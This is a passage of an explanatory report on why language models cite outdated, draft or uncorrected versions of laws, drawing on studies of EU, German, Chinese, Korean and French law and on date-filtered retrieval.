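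Researchers could measure this directly by asking models the same questions with search turned off and looking up every unexpected citation in a table of draft numbers. One match would prove little, because Articles 52, 62 and 71 all exist in the final law and a model could cite any of them by mistake for other reasons. But a model that cited Article 52 for chatbots, 62 for incidents and 71 for fines would almost certainly be reproducing a draft's numbering.

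## Why older and draft wording persists in training data

When legislators change a law, the earlier text stays on the web pages and in the datasets that developers use to train models. Models learn from both versions, usually with no indication of which is out of date.

### How the earlier text builds up

Drafts of a law can attract years of commentary before the final text is published. Law firms, academics and journalists had only drafts of the AI Act to write about until July 2024, more than three years after it was proposed. For most of that time they cited draft article numbers, such as Article 52 for the chatbot disclosure duty, which is now Article 50.

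The final text is published long after the first draft, so a model whose training data ends in December 2024 could have learned from more than three years of writing about the drafts and less than six months of writing about the published law. The old pages also stay online, because a law firm has little reason to rewrite a client briefing from 2022.

Crawlers then copy the old pages again. Developers take much of their training text from Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly saves billions of web pages for anyone to download. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages, 0.7 billion of them at addresses new to its crawls, so about two-thirds were at addresses it had visited before. Some of those pages will have changed since the last visit, but a briefing unchanged since 2022 enters the 2026 crawl with a 2026 date.

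Legal datasets include official texts, often as first published, and little in the wording shows that a text is out of date. An article from the middle of a proposal reads like an article of a law. A superseded article has no warning because its publisher could not know what would replace it.

An example with illustrative numbers shows how these steps add up. Suppose people publish 100 pages a month about the chatbot duty from May 2021 to June 2024, all citing Article 52. From July 2024, they publish 300 a month, all citing Article 50. Nobody edits or deletes a page, and a crawler copies every page each December.

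| December crawl | Pages citing Article 52 | Pages citing Article 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 800 | 0 |
| 2022 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 2023 | 3,200 | 0 |
| 2024 | 3,800 | 1,800 |
| 2025 | 3,800 | 5,400 |
| All five together | 13,600 | 7,200 |

A developer who uses only the 2025 crawl gets the draft number on 3,800 of 9,200 pages (41%). A developer who combines all five crawls and keeps every copy gets it on 13,600 of 20,800 pages (65%), because the oldest pages appear five times. Developers normally remove duplicates, and the more thoroughly they do this, the closer the share should come to 41%.

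### Old versions in web crawls

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, studied this effect using Wikipedia. They took about 5,000 of its most frequently edited articles and collected one version of each per month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured how well various open models predicted the opening of each version, using perplexity:

*perplexity* = exp(−(1 ÷ *N*) × Σ log *p*(*tᵢ*))

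*N* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the text, and *p*(*tᵢ*) is the probability the model gives each token based on the tokens before it. Low perplexity means the model predicts the text well. Cheng and colleagues averaged the perplexities for each month and called the month with the lowest average the model's effective cutoff. A model that has mostly learned the 2019 versions has an effective cutoff in 2019, whatever date its developer advertises.

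RedPajama, one of the open models, was trained on a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but its effective cutoff was in mid-2019. The researchers searched the training data and found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. These older copies came from Common Crawl. Deduplication software missed many of them because the versions differed slightly, sometimes only in their footnote numbers.

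Models trained on a dataset called the Pile did much better. Their effective cutoff matched the March 2020 date of its Wikipedia copy, because the Pile's developers had deliberately included that copy three times. Models trained on a version without the repeats had an earlier effective cutoff. Developers can therefore counteract old text by repeating the right version, if they know which one it is.

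Cheng and colleagues mention legal texts as an example of frequently changing material, but they did not test any, and the newest model they tested dates from early 2024. Later work has found similar problems in newer models. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) repeated the Wikipedia measurement on five more models. It also asked small models from the OLMo 2 family about 18 facts that change over time, and some of the answers were correct for a date earlier than the models' cutoff of around 2023.

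Software libraries, like laws, are revised over time. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tested models on library functions, some of which had changed between releases. On the changing functions, scores fell by 4.8 points from older to newer releases that all came out before the model's training cutoff, and by a further 8.3 points for releases after it. Scores on unchanged functions stayed flat. A model may similarly have trouble recalling a law published shortly before the model's cutoff.

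*ViAdminShift* (2026), the closest parallel to law, tests models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which merged many places into others. Without documents or a date in the question, 12 of 16 models gave only the pre-reform answer for 89% to 100% of a group of merged places. For the other four, including Claude Fable 5.1, the share ranged from 6% to 70%, and it fell to between 0% and 38% when the developer's instructions gave a date after the reform.

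In *ViAdminShift*, many of the models that gave old answers had learned about the reform and could answer correctly when the question named it. A model that has learned about an amendment to a law may similarly describe the old duty unless the question mentions the amendment. *ViAdminShift* suggests that the old map may dominate because more text describes it, but does not measure any training data.

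### Corrections missing from a legal dataset

*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) directly examines legal training data. Its main dataset, EurlexResources, holds 179 GB of text from EUR-Lex in 24 languages. *MultiLegalPile* (Niklaus, Matoshi and colleagues, 2023) describes the larger collection for training legal models that includes this dataset.

The EU texts in the dataset were downloaded between June and August 2022 with the eurlex software package. Ovadek's manual for the package, *Retrieve Data on European Union Law*, shows that a search leaves out corrigenda unless the user asks for them. It also leaves out whether an act is in force and when it stops being valid. The manual describes the October 2026 version, so the 2022 settings may have differed. But Gracia checked 337,204 documents in the dataset and found no corrigenda.

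Gracia collected official corrections that apply to only one language version of an EU act (French, Italian or English), extracted the wrong and the corrected wording from each, and searched for both in the dataset's copy of the act. The dataset had the act for 2,960 corrections, and for 2,082 of those he could distinguish the two wordings by searching. In 1,989 of these 2,082 cases (95.5%), the dataset still had the wrong wording.

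The 95.5% figure is the share of known corrections that the dataset lacks, not the share of EU acts that contain errors. A figure close to 100% is unsurprising for a dataset without corrigenda. Some of the corrections may also have come out after the 2022 download, because Gracia selected them by the date of the act rather than the date of the correction.

The seriousness of the errors matters more. In a random sample of 100, 46 corrections changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of the provision. Whether a correction changes the scope is the most debatable of these judgments, and without that category the number falls to 20. Of the 46, 21 were in acts still in force in October 2026. Three examples, translated where necessary, are:

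| Act | As first published | As corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 2002/15/EC, Article 9(b), French text | Keep records for at least one year | Keep records for at least two years |
| Directive 2014/95/EU, Article 19a, Italian text | An average workforce equal to 500 | An average workforce of more than 500 |
| Regulation (EC) 767/2008, Article 34, Italian text | The Commission keeps the records | The Management Authority keeps the records |

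A compliance document that copied the first wording of Article 9(b) would state a minimum record-keeping period half as long as the correct one. Someone who checked it against the original French text in the Official Journal would find the same wrong period and might approve the document.

Copies of the errors have also spread to other websites. Gracia searched the French and Italian parts of FineWeb-2, a public dataset of web pages, for 1,764 corrected passages and found at least 124 of the original errors (7.0%). A further check lowered the estimate to about 116. Both numbers are minimums because Gracia examined at most five pages per correction. The confirmed copies of 113 of the 124 errors were outside EU websites, so the EU could not remove most of the copies by updating its own pages.

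Similar gaps exist outside law. In a sample of English web pages, Gracia found copies of 60 out of 2,321 errors that the publisher of Internet technical standards had officially confirmed. The scientific dataset peS2o contained about 12,200 retracted papers and did not mention the retraction for 79% of them.

### What models answered about the corrected passages

To see whether models repeat such errors, Gracia wrote 59 questions about serious corrections and had five models answer them without access to documents. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 235B and three from Mistral, and none of the five is among the best models of 2026.

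Most of the 295 answers gave neither version, and only one answer in the whole test said the model did not know. Of the 127 that gave one version, 57 (45%) gave the erroneous one and 70 the corrected one. The uncertainty range for that 45% is wide, from 31% to 60%, because answers to the same question tend to agree. The erroneous share was 53% for corrections to scope and 32% for other corrections. Larger models did not do visibly better than smaller ones.

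On one question, about a safety test for plastics that touch food, all five models answered that the test was optional. That was true of the text as first published, but the corrected text makes it compulsory.

An error rate of 45% is close to what guessing between the two versions would produce. Gracia therefore showed the models each pair of wordings in both orders and asked which one applies.

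| What the model saw | Share of answers choosing the corrected wording |
|---|---|
| The two wordings alone | 53.4% |
| The wordings, the name of the act and the place in it | 53.4% |
| All of this, plus dates and the labels "original text" and "corrigendum" | 92.9% |

Without labels, the four larger models chose whichever wording came second in 82% to 95% of cases, so the 53.4% is little better than guessing. With dates and labels, the same four models chose the corrected wording 99% to 100% of the time, while Mistral 7B, the smallest model, did so only 65% of the time.

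The last version of the test is easy because the label almost reveals the answer. But a company can, with little effort, give a model the same information when it drafts a compliance document. Gracia did not test whether labels in the training data would help in the same way.

### What the study does not establish

Gracia compared a legal model trained on MultiLegalPile with the general model it was built from, expecting the legal model to favour the erroneous wording at least five percentage points more often. The legal model favoured it in 53.0% of 1,602 pairs and the general model in 54.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison therefore did not show that the dataset causes the wrong answers.

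Both models in that comparison are small and fill in missing words, so the result may not carry over to chatbots. The choice of corrections may also hide an effect, because if only the Italian text of an act was wrong, a multilingual model could have learned the right wording from the other language versions. Other language versions would not help a model correct draft article numbers, because the draft numbers were the same in every language.

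The study has other weaknesses:

- **One AI model did the readings.** Anthropic's Claude classified the corrections, wrote the questions and judged the answers. Other sessions of the same model checked the work, so a consistent misreading could have gone unnoticed. ChatGPT and Gemini replaced a planned review by a lawyer, and a law student reviewed only the examples and a few other items.
- **The search rule changed.** The rule behind the 95.5% figure failed its first check, with 24 of 30 cases right. Gracia changed it and it then passed on a new sample, with 30 of 30.
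- **There were no comparison questions.** Without questions on passages that never needed correcting, it is impossible to tell whether models do worse on corrected passages or are simply bad at obscure EU law.
- **The author has a commercial interest.** Gracia co-founded Loxyn, which develops the measurement tool used in the study and knowledge tools for companies, and has applied for patents.

In the study's favour, Gracia published the data and reported the failed checks and wrong predictions. The count of missing corrections is more trustworthy than the results on model answers, because others can repeat the text search on the same public dataset.

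### Whether drafts outnumber the law

Models may give numbers from drafts because their training data contains more draft text than final text. Gracia's study cannot settle this, because it does not count drafts and the wrong wordings in it came from adopted acts that contained errors. It does show that replaced text can stay in a dataset without a label.

*EurlexResources*, the dataset's own description, lists 140.8 million English words of proposals, compared with 223.2 million of regulations, 114.6 million of decisions and 18.9 million of directives. Proposals therefore make up about 28% of the words in these four types. That is a lot of text without legal force, but drafts do not dominate the dataset as a whole.

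The balance between draft and final text can be very different for a single law. Many EU regulations and decisions are short technical measures that the Commission adopts itself, without a proposal to Parliament and the Council. A major law, by contrast, has a long proposal and often several negotiating texts. The AI Act existed only in draft when the download ended in August 2022, so a model trained on EU law from this dataset alone could have learned the proposal's article numbers but not those of the final Act.

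The dataset also leaves out commentary, which probably accounts for most of what people write about a major law. Niklaus and colleagues collected legal web pages for another part of MultiLegalPile by searching a general crawl for patterns such as "Art. 5" or "§ 8". About one page in a thousand qualified. A filter like this keeps briefings on a draft as well as briefings on the adopted law, since both cite articles.

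Draft text probably dominates the training data for laws that were still under negotiation, or only just adopted, at a model's cutoff. This is much less likely for older laws. The Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012 and the legislators adopted it in 2016, so a model trained in 2026 can learn from about ten years of writing about the final text, compared with four years of writing about the drafts.

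### The claim that current law dominates

By contrast, *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) argues that training data over-represents current law because it favours recent and widely cited material, and that models therefore give today's rule when asked about the past. In the paper's French tax example, a model asked for the 2018 corporate tax rate gives the current rate.

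They did not measure any training data either, so the claim is an inference from how models answer. This inference is risky because, as the Vietnamese test shows, a model can have learned both versions and give only one by default.

The claim is still plausible for French tax law because legislators revise the tax code in place. If an official page always shows the latest version, a crawler that returns to it will find only that version. An EU proposal, by contrast, stays online as a separate document after the law replaces it.

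"Current" must also mean current when the developer collected the data. Suppose a model has a cutoff of May 2026 and strongly favours the newest in-force law in its training data. Asked when the AI Act's high-risk rules start, it would give the August 2026 date, which the July amendment has since replaced. The same preference would make its answer too new for a question about 2018 and too old for a question about today. Models could therefore make both kinds of error, so the two claims don't contradict each other.

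German evidence supports the first kind of error, outdated answers about recent changes, more strongly than the second. In *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), models given no documents often applied superseded rules when the law had changed after their training cutoff. The paper calls its evidence for a preference for newer law "mixed". Models did better on questions set after October 2014 than on older ones, but the difference was statistically significant only when they searched the web. Some of the apparent preference for current law may therefore come from search engines rather than training data.

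Which version dominates probably depends on when the law changed and how its publisher handles old text:

| When the law changed | What the training data probably contains most of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | The old law, perhaps with drafts of the new one | The July 2026 amendment, for a model with a May 2026 cutoff |
| Shortly before the cutoff | The old law or drafts of the new one | The AI Act, for a model with a late 2024 cutoff |
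| Long before the cutoff, with old pages still online | Whichever version people wrote about more | An EU directive that a later one replaced |
| Long before the cutoff, with the official page updated in place | The current law | A French tax article last amended years ago |

No study has tested the whole table, and the boundary between "shortly" and "long" will vary with how much people write about each law. In a document about a company's present duties, the main risk is the errors in the first two rows, and drafters can spot these cases by comparing the date of the last amendment with the model's cutoff. The error in the last row is more of a risk in a report on an incident from several years ago, because the model may apply a rule that did not exist at the time.

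## Out-of-date versions of German and Chinese statutes

Researchers test which version of a law models use by asking about cases where the answer depends on the date. Tests on German and Chinese law have measured two errors. Staleness means applying a superseded provision to an event that happened after the law changed. Recency bias means applying the newer provision to an event that the older one governs. Models make both errors often, sometimes while still reaching the right result.

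### How the German test works

Prior and colleagues used six federal statutes: the Civil Code, the Commercial Code, the Code of Criminal Procedure, the Fiscal Code, the Income Tax Act and the Federal Building Code. For most questions, their software picked a section that had changed and gave two versions of it to a language model, Gemini 3 Pro. If the change affected something substantive, such as a right, a deadline or an amount, the model wrote a short case whose answer depends on which version applies.

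Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer reviewed the 697 questions this produced and kept 312. They rejected questions if the change was only editorial, if both versions led to the same result or if the model's answer contained legal errors. Of the 312, 115 concern changes after 1 November 2024, the cutoff the researchers set for this part of the test. In another 113, an older version of a single section governs the case. The remaining 84 need several sections, at least one of them in an older version.

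In one of the 115 questions, a landlord gives a tenant notice on 10 February 2025. The tenant cannot find another home and objects by email on 20 February, citing hardship. The landlord replies that the objection is invalid without a hand-signed letter.

Until the end of 2024, the landlord would have been right to reject the tenant's emailed objection, because section 574b of the German Civil Code required written form, which means a handwritten signature. Since 1 January 2025, the section has required only text form, which means a legible statement on a durable medium that names the person making it. An email meets this requirement, so the objection is valid. An adviser who relied on the old wording would cite the correct section but wrongly tell the tenant that the objection had failed.

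### Answers about changes after the cutoff

In the Thai version experiment, Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave the models the text of the law. Prior and colleagues also tested models without it. They had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 answer the 115 questions separately from memory, with web search, and with version-filtered retrieval. They tried two ways of finding sections for the retrieval, and the results did not differ significantly. The table gives the results for searching by similarity of meaning.

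An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored each answer from 0 to 1 on its outcome, its reasoning, the provisions it cited and the version of the statute it applied. The percentages are the share of answers that got full marks.

| Model and setting | Right outcome | Right version | Fully correct reasoning | Refusals (of 115) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 40% | 14% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.1, web search | 47% | 17% | 3% | 0 |
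| GPT-5.1, version-filtered retrieval | 83% | 75% | 50% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, from memory | 24% | 5% | 0% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, web search | 63% | 56% | 17% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, version-filtered retrieval | 87% | 70% | 51% | 0 |

GPT-5.1's 40% overstates how well it answered from memory. It reached the right outcome in 46 cases but got full marks for the statute version in only 16, so in at least 30 of the 46 it did not fully apply the right version.

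This can happen because many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, and the old and new law give opposite answers. A model that always applied the old law correctly would score 0% on these questions, while one that guessed would score 50% on average. If a model applied the old law to a fifth of them and guessed the rest, it would score 40% on average. This mixture is only an illustration, but it shows that a model can reach 40% without knowing any of the new rules.

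In the tenancy case, a model could correctly conclude that the email was valid but give the wrong reason, that an objection needs no particular form. Someone who checked only the conclusion would approve the answer. If the answer went into a compliance document, a colleague might later rely on that reason to accept an objection made by telephone.

GPT-5.1 never refused to answer from memory. The instructions required the models to rely only on the legal texts provided and to give a fixed reply if these were insufficient. This setting provided no texts, so a refusal would always have been acceptable. Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 times, which partly explains its lower score. It got the outcome right in 28 (30%) of the 93 questions it answered.

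Web search raised the share of right outcomes by 39 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 3.7 but by only 7 for GPT-5.1. Each model decided whether to search, so part of the gap may come from a model relying on its memory instead of checking for amendments.

Version-filtered retrieval worked much better, but about a quarter of the answers still did not get full marks for the version. The filter supplies only text in force on the date in the question, so these errors probably arose because the search missed the right section or the model did not use it properly. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers removed the date filter for some questions.

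### Cases governed by older German law

The other 197 questions test the opposite error, applying the current text to events that predate it. In one of them, a police officer stops a driver in March 2017 and orders a blood sample without asking a judge, although a judge is available. The order was unlawful then, but since 24 August 2017 the police have been able to order samples themselves for certain traffic offences.

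One question that requires several statutory sections to answer concerns an auditor who negligently approved a company's faulty accounts in March 2020, causing the company to lose €1.2 million. Section 323 of the German Commercial Code limited the auditor's liability to €1 million at the time, but the limit for this kind of company is now €1.5 million. The company could recover its whole loss under the current text, but the earlier text governs the case and leaves it €200,000 short.

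Prior and colleagues used newer models for these questions. Each cell shows the share of answers with the right outcome, then the share with the right version.

| Model | Sections needed | From memory | Web search | Version-filtered retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | One | 50% / 35% | 47% / 45% | 73% / 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | Several | 43% / 18% | 39% / 31% | 57% / 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | One | 35% / 15% | 64% / 63% | 79% / 73% |
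| Claude Opus 4.5 | Several | 26% / 10% | 64% / 58% | 74% / 52% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | One | 37% / 12% | 40% / 15% | 50% / 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Several | 27% / 10% | 30% / 11% | 39% / 30% |

When these models answered from memory, they seldom applied the right version of a statute, even though the old version had been in force for years before their training cutoffs. A later cutoff therefore does not solve the problem for a report on a past event.

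With web search, GPT-5.2 applied the right version of a statute more often but reached the right outcome slightly less often. DeepSeek gained very little. It had no search tool of its own, so the researchers' software ran the searches and gave it short extracts from web pages. Such extracts are unlikely to show when the quoted wording was in force.

With web search, average outcome scores were 0.20 to 0.24 higher for cases after October 2014 than for older ones. The paper attributes this gap to search engines favouring recent pages, but it could also arise because few pages quote a statute as it stood in 2006. The version scores are more direct evidence that models apply the wrong text, although they do not show whether that text was too new or too old.

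The test has some weaknesses. A Gemini model wrote the questions and another Gemini model graded the answers. A legal expert who scored 192 of the answers agreed well with the grading model overall (0.751, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but less well on whether an answer cited the right provisions (0.549). The old texts come from buzer.de, a private website, because Germany has no official machine-readable archive of past consolidated versions. A reviewer checking a German citation against the law as it stood in 2017 has the same problem.

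OpenAI and Anthropic have since released models newer than their four in this test. Those models may well state the 2025 tenancy rule correctly, but a fair test of staleness would need questions about amendments passed after their training cutoffs.

### Effective dates and version labels in Chinese law

The German questions combine several steps. A model has to know that a law changed, know when it changed and decide which version governs the case. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LexKairos*, test some of these steps separately for Chinese law. Their benchmark has nine tasks, and three of them ask only about the history of statutes. The researchers' own examples use China's Arbitration Law:

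- When did the 2009 amendment take effect? (27 August 2009)
- Which version was in force on 2 March 1998? (the original)
- Was the original in force on 25 July 1995? (no)

The table gives the accuracy of four of the eight models on these tasks. The first number in each cell is for direct answers and the second is for answers after reasoning.

| Model | Effective date | Version in force | In force or not |
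|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79% / 81% | 60% / 59% | 67% / 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% / 86% | 60% / 61% | 64% / 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84% / 85% | 46% / 58% | 61% / 91% |
| LegalOne-8B (trained on legal text) | 44% / 74% | 25% / 47% | 55% / 87% |

Guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right, so the direct answers in the last column are not much better than chance. Reasoning helps a lot there, probably because the model first recalls the effective date and then compares it with the date in the question.

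It did not help the two strongest models name the version in force. To do that, a model has to recall the whole series of amendments and work out which two the date falls between. On average, in 85% of the errors in this task, the model named the right law but gave the wrong version label.

When GPT-5.4 answered directly, 60% of its label errors were missing labels. The test treats a law without a label as the original version, so GPT-5.4 was in effect citing an outdated text. LegalOne-8B more often added an amendment label when the original was still in force. When GPT-5.4 reasoned before answering, it left out fewer labels but invented more, and its accuracy stayed about the same.

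Outside the test, a missing label would not always matter, because most readers will take "the Arbitration Law" without a year in a compliance document to mean the current version. But the citation then refers to a different text after each amendment, and someone who reads the document years later cannot tell which one the author used.

On other tasks in the benchmark, GPT-5.4 with reasoning counted the days between two events correctly in 98% of questions, but it was right in only 69% when it had to decide whether a legal right had expired under a fixed time limit. These results show that the difficulty is not arithmetic. The second task also requires knowing which period the law sets and which event starts it.

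### Which wording models remember best

A model can name the right version of a statute and still recall its text badly. In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models recite articles of China's criminal and procedural laws as they stood in a given year. Law students chose the articles, whose text had changed substantially between 2000 and 2025.

All the models in the comparison did better on statute versions from 2021 and 2022 than on earlier or later ones. DeepSeek V3.2, the best model working from memory, scored 63 on a scale where 100 is a word-for-word match, which is too low for quoting a law in a compliance document.

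Fan and colleagues attribute the peak to the models' training cutoffs. However, most of the models they tested came out in 2024 or 2025, so the training data probably runs past 2022. The result looks more like that of the Wikipedia study, in which the version a model matched best could be years older than its newest training data. If so, models will tend to reproduce older versions of a statute than their developers' stated cutoffs suggest.

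### Old acts and the 2021 Civil Code

China's Civil Code took effect on 1 January 2021 and replaced separate acts on contracts, property, marriage, inheritance, adoption and torts, among others. Much of their content remains under new article numbers, but some rules changed.

Under Article 11 of the old Succession Law, if a child died before a parent, the child's descendants inherited the child's share of the parent's estate. Article 1128 of the Code extends this rule to the children of a brother or sister who died before the deceased. Updating a citation from Article 11 to Article 1128 therefore also changes who can inherit. For a death in 2019, the old article would normally be the right one to cite.

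Chinese courts still apply the old acts to many disputes about earlier events. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. The courts had applied the old acts in half of them and the Code in the other half. The researchers chose this even split, so it does not reflect how often courts apply each in practice.

Each model received the facts and the plaintiff's claims, without the court's reasoning, and had to list the provisions that apply. The researchers compared the list with the law cited in the judgment:

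*score* = provisions where the model and the court chose the same version ÷ provisions that either of them chose

Suppose the court applied the old Contract Law and the old Security Law, which covered guarantees and collateral. A model that chose the old Contract Law but the Code's rules on security would score 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5. If it also added an irrelevant rule on torts, it would score 1 ÷ 3.

Because of the cost, the researchers tested samples of 100 cases from each half, four times. All nine models in the main test scored above 0.70 when the Code governed and below 0.25 when an old act did. The table shows three of these models and two newer ones added later, each at the highest reasoning setting tested.

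| Model | Old act governs | Civil Code governs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (newer) | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (newer) | 0.33 | 0.74 |

In the main test, between 69% and 94% of each model's errors came from applying the Code where an old act governed. The reverse error never exceeded 14%. This is much stronger evidence of recency bias than the German test provides, because the scoring records whether each model wrongly applied the newer law or the older one.

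The newer models do better on old cases, but part of the gain may come from choosing the old acts more often overall. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.31 higher than Opus 4.6 on old cases and 0.10 lower on cases under the Code. GPT-5.6 Sol shows a similar trade-off between no reasoning and medium reasoning, with its score rising from 0.12 to 0.41 on old cases and falling from 0.79 to 0.68 on new ones.

*CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026), a Korean test, found the same preference. It describes a court decision and a later change in the law, and the model must choose from four options the timing that would lead to the same decision. Guessing would get 25% right. On its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5 was right in only 5% of cases when the older law had produced the decision, compared with 60% when the newer law had. On the next setting up, those figures rose to 43% and 75%. Only 8 of the 100 timing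 questions are about amended statutes, and the rest concern constitutional rulings and changes in case law.

### Knowing the date and choosing the version

The models failed on the old Chinese cases despite having basic legal knowledge. When Huang and colleagues showed them 50 provisions and asked whether each came from the Code or from an old act, the models answered correctly 88% to 100% of the time. They also scored above 80% on 16 questions about the rules that decide when the Code applies.

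These questions are easier than a real case in one important way, because they offer the old law and the new law as the two options, which signals that the version matters. In the main test, the instruction was only to say which provisions apply, so a model first had to detect that there was a choice.

The model also had to identify which event determines whether the old law or China's Civil Code applies. If a court rules in 2023 on a guarantee given in 2016, before the Code took effect in 2021, the old law normally governs despite the date of the judgment. But the date of the agreement is not always decisive. If a contract made before 2021 continues afterwards, the Code's rules on performance can govern a dispute about what a party did after the Code took effect. There are other exceptions, for instance where the old law had no rule on the point.

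Fan and colleagues describe an inheritance dispute from 2001 to 2004 over whether an audio recording could override a notarised will. Under the old Succession Law, it could not. The Civil Code later removed the notarised will's priority, and the comparison systems applied the Code and found that the recording prevailed. To answer correctly, a model had to compare the dates in the case with the date the Code took effect.

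Companies face the same problem with Article 111(2) of the AI Act, the exemption for existing systems. A model could correctly give 2 December 2027 as the start date of the high-risk rules and still wrongly apply them to an unchanged recruitment tool first sold in 2026.

A short reminder can help. Huang and colleagues told models to consider when the events happened and whether the law applies retroactively, without saying which version to choose. At the models' highest reasoning settings, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old cases rose from 0.14 to 0.47 and GPT-5.4's rose from 0.24 to 0.42. Claude Opus 4.6 reached only 0.11. With a longer instruction that explained the rules on retroactivity, the open model Qwen3-80B's score rose from 0.03 to 0.51, the best result in that comparison.

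The researchers tried these instructions only on cases that the old acts govern. A model that chose old law more often in every case would have improved just as much on this test but done worse on cases under the Code. A company should also test such a reminder on questions about current duties before adding it to its drafting instructions.

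## Date-limited search in French tax law

The reminders in the Chinese test left the model to choose which version of the law to use. Software can instead select the version by date and give the model only that text. Cymbler and colleagues tested this on French tax law with a benchmark called FiscalQA Pro. The models got almost every question wrong when they answered from memory or from the current text, but almost every one right when software selected the version.

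### Why ordinary search mixes up versions

Article 219 of the French tax code sets the standard rate of corporate tax, which fell from 33⅓% in 2018 to 25% in 2022 while the article number stayed the same. The 2018 rates in the table come from *Baisse du taux de l'IS*, by the law firm CMS, and the later ones from *IS* (2020), by the French tax administration (Direction générale des finances publiques).

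| Financial year opened in | Turnover below €250 million | Turnover of €250 million or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 28% on the first €500,000 of profit, then 33⅓% | The same |
| 2019 | 28% on the first €500,000, then 31% | 28% on the first €500,000, then 33⅓% |
| 2020 | 28% | 28% on the first €500,000, then 31% |
| 2021 | 26.5% | 27.5% |
| 2022 or later | 25% | 25% |

Cymbler and colleagues simplify by giving a single rate for each year (33⅓, 31, 28, 26.5 and 25 percent). A model that has the right version of the law must still choose the rate that fits the company.

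Ordinary retrieval often searches by meaning. It turns the question and each stored passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and ranks the passages by how closely their embeddings point in the same direction as the question's:

*similarity*(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) ÷ (|*q*| × |*p*|)

Two versions of article 219 that differ in one rate have almost the same embedding, so they get almost the same score for any question, even one that includes the year.

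A search can even rank the right version last. In *VersionRAG*, Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) searched for a setting in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a programming library. The search ranked the 2.0 page last of seven because version 2.0 does not have the setting, while the pages for later versions describe it.

Cymbler and colleagues distinguish four kinds of wrong-version retrieval:

| Kind | What happens | Example |
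|---|---|---|
| Current-law substitution | The search returns today's text for a question about another date | A question about 2018 returns the 25% rate |
| Future-law leakage | The search returns a text that is not yet in force for a question about today | A question in December 2026 returns a version that starts in 2027 |
| Wrong-amendment resolution | The question asks for the text before a named law, and the search returns some other version | "Article 219 before the law of 24 July 2019" returns the 2022 text |
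| Multi-version confusion | The question compares two versions, and the search returns only one | "How did the rate change between 2018 and 2022?" returns only the 2022 text |

None of the four covers the error in which an outdated collection returns superseded text for a question about the law today. Cymbler and colleagues intend their general term, temporal misgrounding, to include this error, but they tested only current-law substitution.

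### How the retriever selects a version

The FiscalQA Pro collection comes from Légifrance, the French government's legal website, which has an interface for downloading each article's full history. Cymbler and colleagues downloaded the tax code, its four annexes and the book of tax procedures, a total of 32,436 versions of 8,076 articles. Article 81, on tax-exempt income, has 94 versions. Each record contains the text, a start date, an end date and a status, such as repealed or not yet in force. Some start dates are as late as 2031 because recent finance laws have deferred some changes.

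The retriever works in six steps:

1. It splits the articles into short passages and indexes three versions of each article: the first, the middle one and the last.
2. When a question arrives, it searches the index by meaning and separately by matching words.
3. It merges the two rankings and keeps the five best articles.
4. For each article, it looks up the version whose start and end dates include the date in the question.
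5. It takes up to 8,000 characters from each of these versions, consisting of the opening and the passages most relevant to the question.
6. It gives the five labelled extracts to the model, which writes the answer.

The merging in step 3 uses a standard method called reciprocal rank fusion:

*score* = 1 ÷ (*c* + *rank by meaning*) + 1 ÷ (*c* + *rank by words*)

The constant *c*, often 60, stops a first place in one ranking from outweighing everything else. With *c* = 60, a passage ranked first by meaning and third by words scores 0.0323, and a passage ranked second by meaning and twentieth by words scores 0.0286.

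The retriever finds the article by similarity, then selects the version by date. For a question about 2018, the best match in step 2 may be a passage from the 2022 text of article 219, but in step 4 the retriever replaces it with the version in force in 2018. In their German test, Prior and colleagues instead removed versions outside the relevant period before searching.

### The experiment with 209 questions

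Eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and five open-weight models, answered 209 questions about 33 articles of French tax law. Each question gives a date and asks for an amount or a rate. Cymbler and colleagues wrote the questions, and a French tax professional reviewed them. Most of the questions concern little-known thresholds and allowances, because models have often memorized headline rates such as the one in article 219.

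| What the model received | Correct answers, mean | Range across models | Right version supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (answering from memory) | 3.0% | 0–12.0% | – |
| The right article in its current version | 2.7% | 0.5–10.5% | 0% |
| The right article in the version for the date | 99.1% | 94.7–100% | 100% |
| Five articles found by the retriever, in the versions for the date | 98.3% | 95.2–99.5% | 99% |

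With version-filtered retrieval, the choice of model made little difference. Gemma 3 27B, a small open-weight model, answered none of the questions correctly from memory and 95.2% of them correctly with the retriever. GPT-5.5 improved from 12.0% to 99.5%.

### Scoring by fixed patterns and numbers

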